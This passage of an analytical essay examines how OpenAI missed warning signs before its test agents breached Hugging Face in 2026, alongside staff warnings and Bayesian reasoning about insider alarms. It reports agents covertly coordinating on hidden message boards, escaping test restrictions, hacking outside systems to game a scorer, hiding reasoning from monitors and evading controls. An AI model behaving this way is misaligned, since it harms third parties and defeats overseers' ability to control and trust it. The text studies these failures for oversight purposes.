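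Follow-up discussions with survey respondents can clear up misunderstandings, but they can bias the survey if the company questions only the people who gave worrying answers, since anyone who wrongly said "no" will never be asked to reconsider. The respondents are also judging their own employer's product, and may know that a "yes" could lead to costly new safeguards.

Staff also estimated that Mythos Preview made them, on average, about four times as productive. Anthropic did not take this to mean that its research was moving four times as fast. Narayanan gives a general reason for caution in a 2026 comment on the company's automation data: people can see their own productivity rise straight away, but real progress becomes clear only in retrospect. For example, a researcher who runs four times as many experiments may learn little from the extra ones.

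Since July 2026 Anthropic's policy has defined its threshold by the pace of AI progress, which outsiders can check more easily than an impression of whether a model could replace a colleague. METR read the employee surveys during its eleven weeks at the company but based its main estimate on benchmark scores, so another analyst with the same data could recalculate the estimate and dispute it.

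## The warning signs OpenAI staff saw before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI employees had seen the first signs of trouble about six weeks earlier. Early that summer, some had watched models do things the company had tried to prevent, which was firmer evidence than the staff opinions of a model collected in Anthropic's surveys.

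The main record of the warning signs is a technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August, along with a summary post. OpenAI wrote both with hindsight. Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* that the technical report includes none of the employees' reasoning. The record is therefore much clearer about what staff saw and did than about what they thought.

### What each group could see

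OpenAI meant many of its agents to work alone and without internet access. In May, during training, some of them began using a shared software service as a message board, where they left notes for one another. In the first note, an agent asked for a missing file. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the board and also saw forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not identify the team or say what its members thought of this.

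On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious activity on the research network. Staff traced the activity to a test of the models' hacking ability and linked it to the message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.

Late on 4 July, heavy use by the agents knocked the shared service offline. The next day, responders found evidence of a break-in that had given administrator-level control of the service. They removed the agents' access, blocked the routes they knew about and rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the message board. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the response did not realise at the time that the board existed or what the agents' communication meant. By the end of 8 July, the agents had built another board and were back on the internet.

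On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into its servers. Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack but did not know which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

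OpenAI discovered its part in the breach almost by accident. On 19 July it received an alert about unusual activity on its own systems, which its agents were also attacking. The next day investigators found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to help cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own breach, and that it had found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. Willison points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI realised only then that the two incidents were the same. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

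Mowshowitz suggests that OpenAI might never have noticed if the agents had attacked only Hugging Face. That seems unlikely, since Hugging Face already had the name of the server, but OpenAI could have taken much longer to find out.

### Why nobody put the parts together

In May the team saw strange behaviour, in June the on-call staff saw a security alert they could trace to a known test, and in July the leaders saw a compromised server. Donald MacKenzie found something similar at the credit rating agencies, where each group analysed only its own layer of a product. OpenAI's explanation is that agents' misbehaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, so recognising it can take specialists from several teams.

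The leaders did not know that agents on separate tasks had been trading discoveries since May. If they had, they would have had good reason to suspect the models as well as the server. OpenAI had trained the main model behind the breach while the first message board was running, and it now thinks that training rewarded agents for finding unofficial ways to cooperate. Rebuilding the software and restarting the tests would have been a sensible response if the software were the only problem, but it did not address the effects of that training.

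The on-call staff's decision in June is understandable. A test of hacking ability would be expected to produce suspicious network activity, so tracing the alert to the test may have seemed to explain it. Staff were also familiar with cheating. OpenAI describes reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the task as intended, as a constant problem that it keeps having to patch. Mowshowitz infers that staff expected models to keep trying to reach the internet and were basically fine with it. If so, they had come to accept the behaviour much as Thiokol's engineers came to accept O-ring damage. The Challenger investigation had memos and sworn testimony to show how that happened, but nobody has published anything similar from OpenAI.

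Some of the most useful evidence was in records that nobody had analysed before the breach. When OpenAI later reviewed the training of the main model involved, it found that agents in one training run had probed their surroundings more often as training went on, and that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had also increased. OpenAI's automatic monitors, which read models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, already covered many training runs but not the tests that led to the breach.

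OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That may overstate how well the monitors work, because the company had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring. Even so, a day's notice would probably have been enough to stop the tests, if whoever received the alert had taken it more seriously than the staff did in June.

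### Where press accounts and OpenAI's differ

OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but its summary post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), uses "should" instead of "could". With "should", OpenAI admits a mistake rather than leaving open the possibility that staff made a reasonable decision that turned out badly. When WIRED asked about the failure to pass the information on, a spokesperson repeated the weaker "could" wording.

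Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reported that the company "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* went further, saying OpenAI "knew in late May" that its models were exploiting a flaw to reach the internet. OpenAI says only that one team saw forbidden internet access, not that the team knew about the flaw. Attributing that team's observation to the whole company hides the main problem, which is that the people who decided to restart the tests in July did not know what the team had seen.

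WIRED was more careful, reporting that the discovery apparently never reached the right leaders. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, had written on X that "we weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point", and that the investigators' theory at the time was very different from what they know now. WIRED also said employees made the discovery "months" before the hack, but 26 May was about six and a half weeks before the first intrusion on 11 July.

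Accounts also differ over the delay in telling the victim. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, counts the ten days from the start of the attack. By the company's own timeline, it made the connection on 20 July and told Hugging Face the same day. If that is right, OpenAI was slow to detect the breach but did not conceal it from Hugging Face, although the headline could suggest that it did.

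Outside security specialists had little sympathy for OpenAI. One of them, Jake Williams, called its failure to detect the activity "nothing short of negligence" in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026). Williams was judging with hindsight too. The phrase "improvised message board" makes the June evidence sound alarming, but it comes from a report written in August. The on-call staff may have described what they saw in much duller terms.

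### What METR and Redwood Research found

OpenAI also let two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spend six days at the company in July and August examining the agents' behaviour. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the data. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

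About 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, including more than 90 per cent of the 533 that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. A few agents refused. Many others recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task but joined because they thought it would help the group.

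The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, according to *Brief independent investigation* (Greenblatt, 2026). They had found a way to produce the required answers within four hours, but they believed the scorer would also check whether they had earned those answers honestly. OpenAI had never included such a check, so the agents gained nothing from the attack. These findings corrected OpenAI's explanation in July, which was that the agents had gone to "extreme lengths" to get the solution to their test.

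Impossible tasks drove much of this. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of these had no solution. Yet those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. Task for task, an unsolved problem was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one:

(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

These findings make the observation in May look more important, because the internal team had seen an early form of the coordination that later made the attack possible. Agents stuck on separate tasks could cheat on their own, but the message board let them divide the work and persuade each other to continue.

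METR could not establish who at OpenAI had understood this. OpenAI limited METR's investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI's own investigation was also out of scope. METR spoke to nine OpenAI researchers, and several people said that the models had tended to create unauthorised message boards since at least May. OpenAI was already investigating when these interviews took place, so some of them may have learned this only after the breach.

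OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published findings, though METR says any removals important to the conclusions were disclosed. The records were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made mistakes, and METR could not rule out that they were sometimes deceptive, so the figures are approximate.

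Still, three outsiders explained the models' motives better than OpenAI had in its first public statement. They needed the company's records and help from its researchers, but not years of experience with those particular models.

### Having the evidence and knowing the risk

The case appears to support the claim that builders see danger before anyone else. OpenAI staff had evidence of unauthorised communication and internet access more than six weeks before the breach. Hugging Face might also have noticed something in late May because, according to OpenAI, agents were already using other people's exposed login details to create a repository on its platform. But Hugging Face could not see the message board inside OpenAI. If an OpenAI employee had announced on 27 June that the company's agents were coordinating in secret and getting around its controls, the warning would have been accurate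 and would have come two weeks before the breach.

But no employee is known to have given such a warning, inside or outside the company. According to the published record, the on-call staff looked at the evidence and judged it tolerable. Hugging Face, the victim, raised the public alarm, much as a hospital rather than the manufacturer exposed the Therac-25's fault. But unlike the manufacturer's engineers, who had never seen the fault, some OpenAI staff had already seen the behaviour that led to the breach.

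OpenAI's staff saw something that outsiders could not, and it bore directly on how the system later failed. The four-step argument for trusting insiders does not hold here at step 3, because the staff did not read the evidence correctly. The second interpretation, that insiders had the evidence without knowing the risk, therefore describes what happened better.

As far as the record shows, nobody who had all the evidence ever made a decision about it, so these events do not show that OpenAI's staff were incapable of recognising the danger. The leaders who restarted the tests did not have the observations from May and June, and the on-call staff may not have known what the team in May had seen. OpenAI also has not published how often its staff notice odd behaviour that turns out to be harmless. If they see a hundred such cases for every serious one, letting the test continue in June was a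 more understandable mistake than it now appears.

The certainty trough does not fit the case neatly either. It predicts more doubt among the people closest to the agents than among their managers, but the on-call staff do not seem to have been worried. Someone on the internal team may have been worried and told a colleague who ignored the warning. In that case the events of May would resemble Roger Boisjoly's experience at Thiokol more than a failure to recognise danger.

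By August, both OpenAI and Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, had called the episode a "warning shot", Cotra in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence. Before July, though, an outsider would have been wrong to take the silence of OpenAI's staff as a sign that the company's tests were under control, even if every employee had been free to speak.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI says it is adding rules for handling models that misbehave to its plan for safety incidents. The rules are meant to specify which behaviours staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve restarting it. They cover concerns raised by employees as well as automatic alerts, so they could give a team like the one in May a clearer way to reach the people in charge.

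The company's monitors now also alert security staff and researchers at any hour when something severe happens. If they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, unlike on the night before the Challenger launch, when engineers who wanted a delay were expected to prove that launching was unsafe.

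However, the 30-minute rule might not have changed the outcome in June. The on-call staff recognised that the event was real and correctly traced it to agents in a test, but decided that it was acceptable. A rule that lists unauthorised coordination between agents as a reason to escalate would have addressed that decision more directly. OpenAI has named such coordination as a possible trigger, but in August it was still working out how severe each kind of behaviour had to be to require escalation.

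OpenAI has also not explained why the employees who knew about the message board apparently did not tell the leaders who needed to know. Messages from May and June might show whether anyone tried. According to WIRED, attorneys general from 15 states have asked OpenAI to preserve its evidence about the breach, and Alabama's attorney general has issued a subpoena.

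## The public warnings by AI lab staff in 2026

As far as the published record shows, no OpenAI employee warned of the Hugging Face breach before it happened. After the breach became public in July 2026, far more lab staff warned about AI than the thirteen people who had signed the "Right to Warn" letter two years earlier, and many gave their names while still employed. Much of what they said was about future systems, but some of it described their daily work, which outsiders can check more easily.

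### From July to November

On 28 July, employees of frontier labs published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement about using AI to do AI research. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating this research, and that AI's abilities might then grow faster than anyone's capacity to understand or control them. Competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, so the signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing everyone down together. They did not ask for a slowdown yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described the tools as something to use "if it ever becomes necessary".

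An early version had 1,171 names, and Willison (2026) gave the count as 1,324 a few days later. The staff behind the 2024 letter criticised their employers, but this time some lab leaders signed too, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and explained why in seven posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. He accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence, AI that surpasses human abilities, and of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that OpenAI's staff had not really taken in what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but carried on because they believed no rival would be as careful (Nolan, 2026,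 *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

The posts had 169 million views within five days, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). Jan Leike's similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, thinks timing explains much of the difference, because the public had turned against data centres in the meantime. Coxon's larger audience is therefore no reason to think his warning was better founded than Leike's.

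People who still worked at Anthropic publicly agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who had led the 2025 experiment on a model with a hidden aim, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, possibly within a few years.

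In early October David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, announced in The Atlantic that he had quit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, quotes his complaint that the company was not taking enough care as it sprinted "from one launch to the next". On 5 October Coxon testified to the New York City Council, which was considering a package of AI bills. Two other former lab researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, testified under subpoena. Turner had left Google DeepMind in June over a contract with the Pentagon.

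On 24 November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported, based on more than two dozen sources, that many staff no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

### What staff said they had seen at work

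Gioino reports that Coxon told the council that AI now writes most of the code at the labs, "and people do not check it that carefully anymore". An outside auditor with access could test this by taking 500 recent changes to a lab's code, finding out how many a person had read before they took effect, and having a second programmer look for errors in those changes. The result would matter because the code may include the programs that train and monitor the next model. No lab is known to have let anybody publish such a count, and without one "that carefully" is too vague to show how much checking people do.

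He also said in Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* that models recognise when they are being tested, and that this is "just a daily fact" of working with them. Outsiders can check this claim against Anthropic's published evidence that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised its safety tests and behaved better in them.

The claims in Mills's report are harder to assess. Her sources said the newest internal models were difficult or even impossible to control in tests, and that some hid their reasoning or wrote a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. These could be the most important kind of withheld facts, but Mills does not name a model or describe a test, and "difficult to control" could mean anything from a model that sometimes ignores an instruction to one that nobody can reliably stop. Her two dozen sources also may not all have witnessed the behavior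 themselves. Mills describes them as familiar with the internal debates, and some of those who described the debates worked outside the two companies.

Outsiders can check the claim that the labs' internal models are very powerful. For example, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians anywhere can read. Outsiders have no equivalent way to check whether the labs can control these models, and labs have more reason to publish what their internal models achieve than how they misbehave.

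Outsiders can learn much more from a lab's published failures than from a general warning. *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026) summarises what Anthropic disclosed about four incidents in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems during hacking exercises that somebody had mistakenly connected to the open internet. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. When Anthropic later replayed the situation, stronger hints that the internet was real made little difference, but the model mostly stopped when researchers told it directly.

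Anthropic's staff had complete transcripts of these incidents but still misread them at first. The company said the models appeared to believe that the systems were part of the exercise. On 9 September it withdrew this claim as too strong, having found that the models had discounted or misinterpreted signs that they were on the real internet. The staff had therefore failed at step 3 of the argument for trusting builders, which is correct interpretation, though they also found and published the correction.

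The disclosure also helps check the claim in Marks's thread that models from several developers had recently "hacked their way out of secure evaluation environments". This fairly describes OpenAI's agents, but it fits Anthropic's incidents less well because internet access had been left open by mistake in those exercises.

Turner's testimony was the easiest to check, though it had little to do with how a model might fail. He said he had sent Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, 25 pages of contract language and oversight measures for the Pentagon deal. Hassabis passed the pages to two policy executives, and Google signed the deal before they had finished evaluating them. An investigator could confirm or refute nearly all of Turner's account because it involves named people and a document.

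Kokotajlo supported his testimony with OpenAI's disclosure about the July breach. He pointed out that the agents had "reasonable-looking scores" on alignment tests but coordinated in secret. It is a good argument, but he had left the company more than two years earlier, and anyone who read the disclosure could have made it.

Robinson objected to how OpenAI works. He wrote that the company "has thrived by trial and error", which is close to David Parnas's description of programming as a trial and error craft, and he argued that more capable AI makes this too dangerous. He wanted AI companies to copy nuclear power plants, where layers of backup keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote. He was an insider saying that the most relevant expertise lies outside the labs. A nuclear safety inspector could judge whether he is right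 about OpenAI's procedures without understanding how a language model works.

OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. An inspector could examine those measures too.

### What staff said their colleagues believe

Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. Outsiders cannot hear those private conversations, but the people he described could have contradicted him, and several instead supported his account. They included Hubinger, Marks and the Anthropic safety researcher Joe Benton, who called it "broadly accurate". Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

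This makes the claim about private beliefs one of the best supported of the warnings, at least for Anthropic, but it is weaker for the industry as a whole. Hubinger, Marks and Benton all work on safety at one company, and people who choose that work are probably more worried than their colleagues to begin with. Employees who thought the July letter was mistaken had no opposing letter to sign. Lichtenberg also describes research on information cascades, in which people who see others endorse a belief copy them rather than use their own judgement, so agreement can look wider than it is. A confidential survey by an outside organisation, covering every department of several labs, would show how common the fear is.

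Such a survey would still establish only that staff are afraid, not whether they have good reason to be. A few of the signers did discuss their reasons. Matthew Rahtz, who works at Google and had spent three years evaluating AI capabilities, wrote that the recent pace of progress had still been "a shock". Stephanie Chan, also at Google, said progress had repeatedly surprised her, even as she kept updating her predictions. Such comments are evidence that AI is moving quickly, but also that people very close to the work have trouble predicting it, which is a reason for caution about the forecasts some of their colleagues make.

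### The forecasts

The numbers lab staff gave in September and October refer to different events, although they sound comparable. The table lists them beside older estimates, one from a 2022 AI Impacts survey of machine-learning researchers, which Nolan cites, and the others from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament.

| Forecaster | Event | Probability | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
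| Coxon | Humanity loses control of AI | More than 50% | None given |
| Turner | AI takeover | About 33% | None given |
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | More than 10% | Within the next decade |
| Typical researcher in the survey | Extinction or a similarly severe outcome | 5% | None given |
| Median AI specialist in the tournament | AI causes human extinction | 3% | 2100 |
| Median superforecaster in the tournament | AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 2100 |

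Coxon's figure does not contradict Hubinger's, since people could lose control of AI and survive. Coxon told the council only that extinction "could" follow. Hubinger's figure is the most precise, and it is much higher than the tournament's estimates even though it covers a far shorter period.

News reports misstated Hubinger's estimate. Coxon had written that the people building AI think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, about four years away, while Hubinger's estimate was for the next ten years. Paddo gave Hubinger's deadline as "this decade". In *'Gambling with our lives'*, Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman reported his probability as under 10 per cent, when he had written that it was over 10 per cent. They included his follow-up, in which he pointed out that Anthropic, in its own risk report, considers present AI unlikely to gain such power. Coxon also said that today's systems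 do not threaten civilisation.

Nobody can verify a figure like Hubinger's, and waiting will not help much. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 10 per cent and another puts it at 1 per cent. If humanity survives, the first had given that outcome a probability of 0.90 and the second 0.99. The evidence then favours the second forecaster by a factor of only

0.99 / 0.90 = 1.1

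Ten years of survival would barely distinguish them, and if the worst happened nobody would be left to compare the forecasts.

Outsiders can more easily assess Hubinger's remark about the missing plan. Marks described what plan there is, which is that the labs hope to make AI models good enough at alignment to align their successors better than people can align models now. Anyone can examine that argument for weaknesses, such as the possibility that the first model in the chain is subtly misaligned and its developers do not notice. If the labs have a better plan, they could show this by publishing it.

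### Whether senior staff worry more

Marks also wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". This fits poorly with Donald MacKenzie's certainty trough, which suggests that executives would be more confident than the people doing the work.

Some of the public record supports Marks. Amodei, Pachocki and Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, all signed the July letter. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman called the Hugging Face incident the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally", and said AI development might have to be paced to give society time to adapt. But chief executives are quoted far more often than junior engineers. Showing that concern rises with seniority would require knowing what share of people at each level is worried, and Marks gave no figures. He may have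 been generalising mainly from Anthropic.

If he is right, the trough could still hold, because it describes confidence in a technology, and confidence can be alarming. A military planner who trusted the accuracy figures was reassured that the missiles would hit their targets. An AI executive who trusts the forecasts of rapid progress believes that superhuman systems are close. The executive may be as sure of the technology as the planner was, and frightened for that reason.

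Seniority also means something different at an AI lab than it did at NASA. Chris Olah co-founded Anthropic and leads its interpretability research, so he is both senior and close to the work. Gold and colleagues recall that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they were worried about safety. Anthropic's most senior people were therefore concerned before the company existed, and their concern need not come from anything they have seen since.

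Several employees of frontier labs told Mills they felt that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks are, which fits the certainty trough much better. Some of her sources also feared that executives would choose profits over safety. She does not say how many people held these views or which companies they worked for.

These employees and Marks could both be right. An executive can believe that superintelligence might kill everyone and still not know what last week's tests found. OpenAI's leaders restarted their hacking tests in July without realising that the agents had a message board. However much executives worry about distant dangers, they need to hear about early anomalies to stay in touch with present ones. Staff may also be judging executives by their decisions, and an executive who is frightened but keeps building because a competitor will not stop looks to them much like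 one who is not frightened.

A better test would be to ask people at every level the same narrow question, such as how likely a particular internal model is to evade its monitors in the next three months, and then compare their answers with what happened.

### Objections to the warnings

Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes the chips that many AI developers use, said the worries were "made up", according to Martindale (2026), in *AI leaders clash over safety fears*. He was not dismissing the technology itself, since the Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that he had greeted OpenAI's new Astra model with the words "AGI has arrived", meaning artificial general intelligence. "Made up" could mean that lab staff do not really hold these fears, which is hard to believe after so many of them confirmed the fears in public. It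 could also mean that the fears have no basis. Whether the fear of extinction has a basis is still an open question, but the milder worry that models will do serious things nobody asked for can no longer be called baseless. Huang also has an obvious interest in the labs continuing to buy chips.

Other critics think the warnings serve a commercial purpose. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) describes their argument that Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate how powerful their products are in order to raise their valuations, and invite regulation that would protect them from smaller rivals. Both companies did have a financial motive, as they were preparing to sell shares to the public when Coxon resigned. Nolan reported that Anthropic's valuation could approach $2 trillion.

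Coxon replied persuasively, telling Axios that he had nothing left to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He had left the company after four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested. He still owns equity in OpenAI, but he had just told millions of people that its staff did not grasp the stakes, so he was probably not trying to raise its price. Like the $1,000 a day that Parnas gave up, the sacrifice shows that he was sincere but does not establish whether he was right.

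His sacrifice is not evidence that Hubinger or Marks were sincere, since they kept their jobs. But their statements don't fit the marketing theory well. "We have no plan for controlling our future product" is a poor pitch to a cautious corporate customer, though it might impress an investor who cares only about how powerful the product will be. A subtler version of the objection, which is harder to answer, is that labs may attract firm believers in rapid progress, who will give frightening interviews without anyone in marketing asking them to.

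In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport takes the danger more seriously than Huang does and blames the labs for creating it. He does not believe that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own. In his view, the recent incidents involved one narrow type of system, an agent with hacking tools and few restrictions that runs unsupervised for days. He says the companies could stop building these agents tomorrow with almost no loss of revenue, and that Hubinger's talk of "AI" in general makes their choice to build them seem inevitable.

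Anthropic's account of its own incidents partly supports Newport, since the models were doing hacking exercises without the safeguards that customers get. But the labs also want agents to do AI research, which is likely to require long, lightly supervised work too. Newport's remedy would remove the hacking tools, but it would do less about the acceleration that worried the people who signed the July letter, unless the labs also gave up automating research, which would be a far bigger sacrifice.

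In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) complains that Coxon's posts were vague, offered no proof and gave the public nothing to do. Coxon named no project to shut down or law to pass, and he shared no emails or screenshots. She quotes Ian Krietzberg, a journalist at Puck News, who said Coxon was "not blowing the whistle" on either company because he revealed no private information about them.

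The complaint about remedies is fair for the original posts, which mainly urged other researchers to reconsider their work, but not for the warnings as a group. The July letter contained a specific request to the US government, and Robinson proposed copying the nuclear industry. Coxon himself told WIRED that Anthropic and OpenAI could start by agreeing on limits on AI that improves itself, and that international agreements could follow.

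The complaint about proof is stronger, but it assumes that Coxon was accusing Anthropic of hidden misconduct. He told Axios he had not seen the company compromise safety, and in the WIRED interview he called it "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI. This is hard to reconcile with his post saying that neither company was acting responsibly, unless he meant that joining the race is irresponsible however careful a company is. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* interprets him in roughly this way, as saying that the safety work is real but inadequate to the pressure it operates under. No screenshot could prove that, and if he did have damaging documents, publishing them would have been risky because California's whistleblower law does not explicitly protect disclosures to the public.

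Forlini grants that a warning without details may make it easier for other insiders to speak, since they would not feel they had to prove everything. It could equally lead to many more warnings that nobody can check.

### The model that OpenAI shelved

Most of this argument was about future systems, but at the end of September OpenAI cancelled the launch of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Constantin reports that it had failed the company's own safety tests. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said it fell short of company standards on alignment, according to the Reuters report *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (September 2026). Reuters also cited a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

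OpenAI based this decision on a result that fell below its standard, so nobody had to trust a forecast or weigh an employee's motives. Thiokol's engineers had no such agreed limit to point to before the Challenger launch. The cancellation also counts against the fear that executives will always put profit first, though it is only one decision and came after a summer in which OpenAI's agents had caused a public scandal.

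A failed test deserves more trust than a passed one, because a model that recognises a test has little reason to pretend to be deceptive. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195*. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether it has better aims or is only better at spotting tests.

Cancelling a launch also does not make a model harmless inside the company. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills. Mills reports that staff at both labs have debated reserving future frontier models for internal use. That would protect the public from misuse of those models, but it would also prevent outsiders from finding faults in them, as Fritz Hager did at the Tyler hospital and Jan Betley's team did with GPT-4o. Outsiders would then depend even more on what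 the staff chose to tell them.

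## How much an insider's warning should change an outsider's mind

An outsider who depends on what a lab's staff say can use probability theory to judge how much weight to give a warning. A warning is evidence of danger only to the extent that insiders warn more often about dangerous systems than about safe ones. If they would warn equally often about both, a warning should not change the outsider's mind.

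### The arithmetic of one warning

Imagine 1,000 systems, 20 of which are dangerous. Before hearing anything else, a listener should give each system a 2 per cent chance of being dangerous. Suppose insiders warn about 80 per cent of the dangerous systems and 20 per cent of the safe ones. They then give 16 correct warnings and 196 false alarms, so the chance that a system is dangerous, given a warning, is

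16 / (16 + 196) ≈ 7.5%

If insiders warn about only 5 per cent of the safe systems, there are 49 false alarms, and the chance becomes

16 / (16 + 49) ≈ 25%

These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for AI. But they show how much the value of a warning depends on the rate of false alarms, which listeners rarely ask about. If insiders warned about every dangerous system but also about 20 per cent of the safe ones, a warning would raise the estimated risk to only about 9 per cent.

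The calculation is shorter with odds:

odds after the warning = odds before × (chance of a warning if dangerous ÷ chance of a warning if safe)

Statisticians call the fraction in brackets the likelihood ratio. It is 80 ÷ 20 = 4 when insiders warn about a fifth of safe systems, and 80 ÷ 5 = 16 when they warn about a twentieth. The result also depends on where the listener starts:

| Risk before the warning | Risk after, if the ratio is 4 | Risk after, if the ratio is 16 |
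|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2% | 7% |
| 2% | 7.5% | 25% |
| 10% | 31% | 64% |

For a rocket, the starting estimate of the danger can come from the record of earlier rockets, as it did for the shuttle's range safety officer. An AI model more capable than any before it has no such record. Two people who agree about how reliable a warning is can therefore still disagree about the danger, because they started from different estimates.

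The likelihood ratio also depends on what the insider says. If an engineer falsely reports that a named model failed a named test on a certain date, an investigator could quickly refute the claim, so few people would invent one like it. A prediction of catastrophe within ten years can't be refuted so quickly, and honest people can easily make that prediction about a system that turns out to be safe.

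A risk of 7.5 per cent means that the system is probably fine, but it may still be a good reason to wait. If an accident would be 20 times as bad as a delay, and the delay would prevent it, waiting is worthwhile whenever the risk is above 1 in 20, or 5 per cent. The operator should therefore go ahead when the estimated risk is 2 per cent, but wait once the warning has raised the estimate to 7.5 per cent.

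Silence is also evidence, but fear can make it very weak evidence. If insiders warn about 80 per cent of dangerous systems and 20 per cent of safe ones, the absence of a warning lowers the chance that a system is dangerous from 2 to 0.5 per cent. But many people keep quiet. *The Sound of Silence* (2019), from the Office of the Public Sector Integrity Commissioner, reports that a sense of futility and fear of retaliation were the main reasons Canadian public servants in its focus groups didn't speak up. Suppose such fears suppress three quarters of all warnings, true and false alike, so that the rates fall to 20 and 5 per cent. A warning still raises the risk from 2 to 7.5 per cent, because insiders are still four times as likely to warn about a dangerous system as a safe one, but silence lowers it only to 1.7 per cent.

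### What many signatures add

If a second insider warns independently, the listener multiplies the odds of danger by the ratio again. Starting from a risk of 2 per cent, two warnings with a ratio of 4 each raise it to about 25 per cent, and ten raise it above 99.99 per cent. Few people would be that sure of a danger because ten colleagues had signed a letter, and they would be right to be less sure, because colleagues are seldom independent.

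Two warnings are independent if, among equally dangerous systems, one does not make the other more likely. Somebody who always repeats a colleague's warning adds no information, so the risk stays at 7.5 per cent. If the second person copies the colleague half the time and judges separately otherwise, the second warning has a ratio of 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5, and the risk rises to about 11 per cent.

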